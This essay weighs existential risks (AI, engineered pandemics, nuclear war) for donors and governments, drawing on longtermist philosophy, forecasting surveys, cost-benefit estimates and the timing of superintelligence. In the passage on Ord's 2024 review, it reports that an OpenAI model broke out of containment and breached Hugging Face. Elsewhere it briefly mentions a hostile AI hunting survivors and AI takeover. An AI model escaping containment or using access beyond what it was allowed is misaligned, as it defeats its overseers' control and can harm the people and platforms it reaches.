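Critics such as the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni find both replies incomplete. A card player can work out the odds of the next card because they know what is in the pack. Someone planning for the next million years doesn't know all the possible outcomes, and the ones they miss may determine whether the plan does good or harm. The catch-all also needs a value, and setting it at zero assumes that unforeseen benefits and harms balance, which nobody has shown. Insurers can use records of past claims to decide how much money to set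 aside for unforeseen ones, but nobody has records of how million-year plans turned out.

Greaves and MacAskill also respond to doubts about tractability by suggesting that we fund research or save money until someone finds a project that works. This is a good answer if our ignorance is temporary and we trust later people to use what they learn well. It is much weaker if we can't tell whether helping our descendants makes the far future better.

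Unawareness is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know the expected value of a project over millions of years. But it also applies to bednets if we count all their effects, and a donor who applied the argument consistently would have no impartial reason to prefer buying bednets to burning the money. Sylvester Kollin and colleagues suggest "bracketing", or setting aside the effects we are clueless about and comparing the rest. The donor would then usually compare near-term effects, although it can be hard to choose which effects to set aside without being arbitrary.

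### Doubting survival and doubting the project

A donor can be sure that a project reduces extinction risk and still doubt that humanity's survival is good. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we cannot judge whether it would be good for the world a billion years from now. Perhaps humanity is bound to destroy itself eventually and ruin the planet for other species. If so, dolphins and their descendants might have a billion good years if humanity died out peacefully now.

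Schwitzgebel even imagines a case for nuclear war. Suppose a war had a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightened the survivors into reducing extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel does not endorse either story, but argues that we have no good way to show that they are less plausible than longtermists' own stories.

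Tarsney doubts that survival has an expected value close to zero, because the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. Someone who is clueless can reply that they can't tell whether the value is positive or negative, which is different from claiming that it is zero.

Schwitzgebel also argues that any effect we have on the distant future is negligible. If an action's intended effect has a 50% chance of surviving each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is far below 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. But this assumes that nullifying events occur at about 50 times Tarsney's threshold rate with space settlement. Longtermism also doesn't depend on effects a billion years from now. In Tarsney's model with space settlement and one nullifying event per 100,000 years, 99% of the grant's value comes within about a million years.

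Schwitzgebel accepts that we can make humble guesses about the next thousand years. At 10 billion lives per century, that period contains 100 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, that is enough lives for AI safety work to beat bednets, but far too few for pandemic preparedness to do so.

Someone may be certain that extinction would be terrible and still not know whether a particular treaty, research programme or campaign makes it less likely. A treaty to slow AI might drive development into secret laboratories, and research on dangerous viruses could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. Friederich thinks that people trying to do good in the near term can limit the problem of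 complex cluelessness, whereas Greaves had recommended responding to it by focusing on projects aimed at the long term.

### Which work do these doubts affect most?

Doubt about whether humanity's survival would be good weakens the long-term case for preventing extinction equally for every cause of extinction, so it does not change how those risks rank against each other. It is less of a problem for work to prevent a permanent tyranny, because many people would be alive with or without the tyranny. But that work may also change the risk of extinction, and if it does, some of the doubt applies to that work too.

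Nullifying events can affect how risks rank, because another intelligent species might replace humanity after a pandemic but not under a hostile AI. If later catastrophes and the rise of a replacement species each have a rate of one in a million per year, then in Tarsney's model with space settlement, preventing the AI catastrophe is worth nearly five times as much as preventing an equally likely pandemic.

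Doubts about whether a project will backfire are strongest for attempts to change values, political institutions or rival governments' strategies, because the results depend on the reactions of many people over a long time. They are weaker for stockpiling protective masks or tracking asteroids. AI work includes both technical research and political strategy, so it is more exposed to these doubts than most pandemic preparedness. But in the invented comparison where AI work leads by 12 to 1, it would lose that lead only if it had more than about a 46% chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to reduce it.

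A donor who doesn't know whether that chance is 10% or 60% can't rank the risks by their long-term effects, and has to rank them by the deaths of people alive today instead. In the invented comparison, that puts pandemics ahead of AI.

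## How likely is each catastrophe?

To rank risks by how much good a donor's money could do, we need to know roughly how likely each catastrophe is. The best-known estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives the chance that each risk causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord put it at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. His total for all risks is about 1 in 6.

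### How Ord reached these figures

Ord bases his estimate of natural risks, such as asteroids, on how long humanity has survived, which is about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of causing human extinction each century, the chance of our surviving this long would have been about 1 in 500 million. At 0.1% per century it would have been about 14%, so the true rate is probably not much higher than 0.1%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes two limits to this argument that Ord accepts. Past survival is weaker evidence about natural pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. It is also weaker evidence about permanent collapse than about extinction.

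The argument can't be used for technologies that are new or do not exist yet. Ord's figures for these are personal judgements meant to show the right order of magnitude, and he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. The nuclear figure is low because scientists know of no way a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone. Much of the climate figure came from the possibility that the planet would warm far more than expected.

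Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. Climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the warming likely to follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in early 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, Ord saw large changes in both directions. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, much faster than any earlier vaccine, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord gave no new estimates because none of the old ones had changed much.

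Some of what Ord said about AI in 2024 has dated. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents and might level off near human ability. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a collection of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI published in October.

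### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's figures are one person's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, argued with each other and revised their forecasts. The organisers couldn't reward people for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid them for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

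The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table compares their extinction forecasts with Ord's estimates, which also cover permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. "Experts" here means specialists in the risk concerned.

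| Risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

AI has the highest estimate in every column, but superforecasters put it at 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens, and experts at only 3 times theirs. Even the superforecasters' figures are higher than those Greaves and MacAskill used in their calculations, 0.1% for AI and 1 in 22,000 for pandemics.

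Which risk ranks second is much less certain. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that every group considered biological risks the least likely of the three to cause extinction. The specialists' median forecasts seem to conflict with this, but only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the organisers also kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament, so nobody had to defend those forecasts in debate.

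The order changes if the question is about catastrophe rather than extinction. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.1% chance. Dividing their extinction medians by these figures suggests that about 1 in 50 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers a likely explanation. People in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably any winter that followed, whereas a hostile AI could hunt down survivors.

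### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

Few people changed their minds after three months of argument. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. They mostly agreed about how AI would perform on tests in the next few years, and most people in both groups expected human-level AI by 2100. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose only to 1%. The main disagreement was therefore about what human-level AI would do.

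The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides to find out why they disagreed. It reports that the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

Differences between the participants probably explain some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, said he met no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype.

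People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect each person's general attitude to danger. If so, we may learn more from how someone ranks the risks than from any single estimate, because a tendency towards alarm would raise all of their estimates.

### What the forecasters got wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability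 of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

The experts' success on some questions is weak evidence that they were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

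The surprises still matter to anyone who thought the risk from AI was low because they expected slow progress, but much less to someone who expected powerful AI all along and thought people would control it.

### What forecasters think in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had revised their forecasts about twice as much. Even so, AI may be progressing faster than they expect. In April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May,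 before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The next survey, in May and June, asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

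| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought these two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. AI's recent results in mathematics make the slow scenario harder to believe, but they are not evidence that machines will match the best humans at physical work by 2030.

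AI's rank also depends on how fast AI progresses. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow. With slow progress, nuclear war alone could rank above AI, as it did for superforecasters in 2022.

These forecasts count deaths, so they leave out a permanent tyranny that kills few people. On the closest question the panel answered, the median expert gave about a 25% chance, assuming rapid AI progress, that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is alarming, but countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, so it is not a forecast of permanent tyranny.

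### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is slightly older and is the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, so neither average represents a shared opinion.

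Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and connected it with effective altruism's interest in speculative dangers. The survey's organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics had underestimated its methods, partly because an earlier report had described them too briefly. They also checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely than others to respond.

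Selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

Several researchers at leading companies gave much higher figures in September 2026. After a colleague resigned over the danger, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% without a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human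 extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These researchers know the newest systems better than almost anyone, which is a reason to take them seriously. But journalists report the views of those who speak out, while a survey also includes researchers who aren't worried. Their estimates also rest on different assumptions and cover different periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

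Other recent headlines are about much smaller disasters. In a 2026 study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

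### What biosecurity experts think

Forecasts about engineered pandemics are fewer and weaker. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly risk that people cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills at least 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the first rate gives about a 3% chance of such an epidemic and the second about 14%.

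An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but Covid killed about 250 times as many and did not threaten humanity's survival. To work out the chance of extinction from a forecast for 100,000 deaths, we would therefore also need to estimate how often an epidemic that reached that size would go on to kill everyone.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that the existing surveys can't support confident conclusions. The institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 study, which it said would take 5 to 15 hours, and only 3% completed it. Many participants in the 2022 tournament already worked on existential risk. The post treats a 2026 survey of very experienced specialists as better evidence. Those specialists were slightly more worried about natural pathogens than engineered ones, but only 13 responded.

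### Are the high estimates too high?

Thorstad argues that estimates such as Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics go far beyond the evidence. A pathogen that killed everyone would have to be extremely lethal and infectious, and reach people in very isolated places. Few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and those that have tried to make biological weapons have often failed. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* puts the existential risk at about 1 in 10 million, because a significant number of people would almost certainly survive and could continue civilisation.

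Ord responds to the point about motives by arguing that biotechnology is getting easier to use. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that someone both wants to and can rises as more people gain the ability. Ord's figure also includes collapses from which humanity never recovers. Commenters on the post suggest that survivors might struggle to rebuild an industrial economy, because we have already used up the most accessible fuels and minerals. They also mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might spread through the environment and evade immune systems.

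These replies make 1 in 10 million look overconfident, but they don't establish 1 in 30. The critics are right that killing everyone is much harder than killing millions, and nobody has shown how often a collapse would be permanent.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues more broadly that a margin of a factor of three either way is too narrow for questions like these. One commenter suggests that the margin may come from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by a factor of at most about 3.2. The margin would then reflect Ord's rounding, and the real uncertainty could be much larger.

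The post also describes some of the less famous entries as surprising. Ord gives 1 in 50 to a mixed category that includes nanotechnology and tyranny, and 1 in 30 to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. The second figure equals his estimate for engineered pandemics and is over 30 times his estimate for nuclear war, but nobody can examine how an unforeseen danger would cause a catastrophe.

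Another reason for caution about the top-ranked risk is that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose five risks each have a true probability of 1%, and our estimate of each is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimate is 3%. We would then prioritise a risk that is no likelier than the others. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what we expected before studying the risk, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. The estimate for AI would therefore move more than the estimate for asteroids, for which we have good data.

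But it is hard to know which prior to adjust the AI estimate toward. Humanity's long survival of natural disasters implies a very low one, though that record includes no period with machines more capable than people. Someone who starts from the fate of species that met a more capable competitor would choose a much higher prior. The optimizer's curse is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead, but it doesn't show how large AI's lead really is.

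### Why no track record can settle the numbers

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a common disaster by starting from how often it has happened. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill over a million people within ten years. There have been four such pandemics in the past century, which implies a chance of about 33%, and the group settled on 22%. If the group made many forecasts like this, we could check whether events it calls 22% likely happen about 22% of the time.

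We can't use outcomes to judge forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival tells us little about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 0.4% chance of killing everyone by 2100 and another gives it 3%. If humanity survives, the first will have assigned 99.6% to what happened and the second 97%. The Bayes factor between them is only 1.03, so survival would be very weak evidence for the first forecast over the second.

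Questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will accept by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. But results from the earlier questions already show that people who make good short-run forecasts can still disagree enormously about extinction.

Small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities. Experts probably have firmer opinions, so the wording should affect them less, but nobody knows by how much.

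Agreement between forecasters isn't always good evidence either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among humans. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys. Earlier estimates can also influence human forecasters. The tournament gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, several of which were 5%, and this may have influenced the experts' 3%.

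### When one catastrophe belongs to two categories

If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen, some surveys would count the result as an AI catastrophe and others as a pandemic. Kauk lists AI-enabled bioterrorism as one way for AI to cause extinction, whereas the 2025 study of biosecurity experts treats it as an epidemic with a human cause. In that study, the annual risk is 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% with the more capable AI systems, so AI accounts for four-fifths of the higher figure.

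The choice of category can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the total risk is 5%, and only the labels differ.

| How to count AI-assisted pandemics (2%) | AI, including takeover (2%) | Pandemics, including those without AI (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| As AI catastrophes | 4% | 1% |
| As pandemics | 2% | 3% |
| As both | 4% | 3% |

The last row adds up to 7% because it counts the AI-assisted pandemics twice. Anyone who combines an AI estimate from one survey with a pandemic estimate from another may unknowingly count these pandemics twice or leave them out.

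Ord's AI category is also ambiguous. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* asks whether the 1 in 10 covers only AI systems that seize power, or also people misusing obedient systems and AI making nuclear war more likely. Some experts on the 2026 panel found it hard to imagine any future catastrophe in which AI played no part, so they attributed more of the total risk to AI. Others thought nuclear war and pandemics were serious dangers even without AI.

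A donor can avoid the problem by asking how much a particular project would reduce the total risk. Better air filters in public buildings would slow a pandemic whether or not AI helped to design the pathogen. If an AI company stops its language model from helping with bioweapons, that would prevent only AI-assisted bioweapons, but its work on controlling its models might also prevent an AI takeover.

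## Can extinction risk be a priority without longtermism?

With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so someone who gives no weight to future lives could still count extinction among the world's largest problems. Several writers made this argument in 2022, the year MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*.

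In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander thought that talk of the distant future put people off, and suggested telling them instead that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. To find a case where they would, he had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain, which nobody can do, and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the short-termist values the two options equally, while the longtermist prefers the chance of preventing the war.

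The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022) that the real dispute is over facts. If researchers studying bednets found a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within decades, they would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but nobody would need a theory about future generations to want it stopped. He thought the same was true of AI.

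Some people who work on these risks reason this way. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda doubts the total view, gives people alive now priority over distant generations and doesn't call himself a longtermist. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), he argued that to prioritise extinction risk, it is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has mixed feelings about whether creating a happy life is as good as preventing an early death. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that he would still focus on AI risk without assuming that it is, because the risk is so large and neglected, but that he was less sure about working on very small risks.

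### What should a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley make the case in the most detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

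The test relies on the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this by asking people what they would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or by looking at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

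Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Since such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

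They then propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, laboratory safety, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate it would cost less than $400 billion and assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 is a better estimate. The table shows their most cautious calculation and a more favourable one.

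| | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 | 917,000 |
| Value per life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit after discounting | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

Even the cautious calculation counts some people who are not yet born, but about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive in 2025. The programme therefore passes the test even if only their benefits are counted. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters and every life saved abroad.

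The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This illustrates the estimate but gives little reason to believe it. The programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85% per decade, and more than half if the true risk is ten times lower.

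A government could also accept the overall result and still doubt the AI part of the programme. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for pandemics and only $10 billion is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk.

### The role left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would justify more than voters would accept. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists large salaries not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone from outside.

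They think longtermists lose little by settling for the cost-benefit test, because the best ways of preventing extinction also save many lives soon and so pass the test, and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

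"Little" here refers to the reduction in risk, and a strong longtermist may still value a small reduction enormously. If the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives, reducing the risk by another thousandth of a percentage point is worth a billion of them. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that no democracy would keep such a policy for long, and that people who fear what longtermists would do with power may refuse to work with them. They therefore want longtermists to commit, privately as well as publicly, to using the cost-benefit test in politics.

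Longtermism would still have a role in persuading citizens to pay for things that mainly help later generations. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild, for example, would save hardly anyone alive today. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

Judging risks by present lives also moves nuclear war up the list. Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is about a thirtieth of his estimate for engineered pandemics. But if the AI and pandemic catastrophes in his estimates would kill everyone and a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the expected deaths over a century are 800 million from AI, 250 million from nuclear war and 240 million from engineered pandemics.

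### What should a donor pay?

Shulman and Thornley's programme is harder to justify for a donor who can help anyone in the world than for the American government. The cautious version would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the programme cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost would fall to $16,000 per life. Both figures are far below the $7 million at which the government values a life, but GiveWell's top charities save a life for around $4,500.

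Gregory Lewis made an early estimate for donors of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He started from 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, who would lose 247 billion years of life if humanity went extinct. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a programme that removes a hundredth of each year's risk for $1 billion a year. These inputs imply a cost of about $4,000 per year of life saved. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he estimated a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. That is better value than much health spending in rich countries but far worse than the best global health charities, which save a year of life for roughly $100.

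In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) questioned whether concern for present lives is enough to justify prioritising extinction risk, but his result was more favourable. He estimated that saving a present life costs $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through pandemic work and $1,250 through preventing nuclear war, against $4,500 through GiveWell's charities. Because these figures are rough, he considered them too close together to justify strongly prioritising extinction risk, especially since work on animal welfare might do as much good as saving a life for $450.

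Lifland's $375 per life is about $12 per year of life, about 350 times less than Lewis's inputs imply. Both count only present lives, so the gap comes from their estimates of risk and cost, not from ethics. Lifland assumes a 10% risk from AI, while Lewis assumes a 1% risk from all sources. Removing a hundredth of the risk would cost $3 billion in total on Lifland's assumptions and $100 billion over the century on Lewis's.

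Lifland's ranking also depends on how he adjusts his cost estimates. He starts from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that removing 1% of the pandemic risk would cost $250 billion, then divides the cost by about 100 because that estimate was conservative. For nuclear war, he starts from the same figure but divides it by only 10. If he had divided by 100 in both cases, preventing nuclear war would cost $125 per life saved and rank first. If he had divided by 10 in both, pandemic work would cost over $10,000 per life saved and rank below bednets.

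Nanda's two thresholds have the same problem. If $1 billion removes a hundredth of a 1% risk, it saves present lives at $1,250 each. For a 0.1% risk, Nanda's minimum for disease, the cost rises to $12,500, so the work would have to be unusually effective to beat bednets. One commenter on Lifland's post added that the next dollar probably does 10 to 100 times less good than the average dollar of the first billion, which would raise the cost per life for AI from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500.

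Yglesias answered Lifland that ranking causes this way is "a little bit fake". He could not usefully write about AI in all five of his weekly columns, and giving a tenth of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund took nothing away from the columns he did write. This fairly describes the choices of a columnist, and of many people whose skills suit only one cause, but it doesn't help a foundation decide where to send its next $100 million.

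### How fragile is the agreement?

MacAskill agreed that governments should do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But in a reply to Alexander, he called the agreement between longtermists and non-longtermists "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money goes into reducing risk or as the evidence changes.

Longtermists and present-focused donors both want more spending on preventing extinction while hardly anyone funds it, but they could disagree as funding grows because they would stop at different points. If a donor counts a trillion future lives as well as the 8 billion people alive now, preventing extinction becomes 126 times as valuable. If returns are logarithmic, that donor should keep funding the work until total spending is 126 times the level at which a present-focused donor would stop.

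Extinction risk could also stop being a priority over time. Lewis points out that a donor who cares only about people alive today has little reason to work on dangers that will arise late in the century, because fewer of those people remain alive each year. People who care about everyone who will exist regardless of what we do, including those not yet born, don't have this problem. They would still think it terrible to plant a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years.

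MacAskill also worried about what people will do if they join only because they fear dying soon. If AI progress slowed, they might leave instead of looking for the next best way to help the future. They might ignore the danger that people learn to control AI and then lock in bad values, which MacAskill thinks would lose a large share of the future's value. Or they might decide that AI's benefits to them personally are worth the risk, and try to speed up its development.

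### A year's delay or a percentage point of risk

That last possibility arises because people die while they wait. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, each year without it would mean up to 62 million deaths it could have prevented. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The table shows how much a one-year delay must cut the risk to save more lives than it loses, ignoring other dangers that might strike in the meantime.

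| Lives that count | Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | All | 0.78 points |
| 8 billion alive now | A tenth | 0.08 points |
| 8 billion now and 1 trillion later | All | 0.006 points |

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Someone who counts only present lives and expects AI to prevent every death should wait nine years, when the risk would be about 8%. Counting a trillion future lives as well would extend the wait to 55 years and lower the risk to about 0.06%. People with these two views would both want to delay for the first nine years, and would disagree only from the tenth.

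In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risks and benefits of building superintelligence in years of life, counting only people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

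These limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often months. In many cases he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to test. He also finds that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

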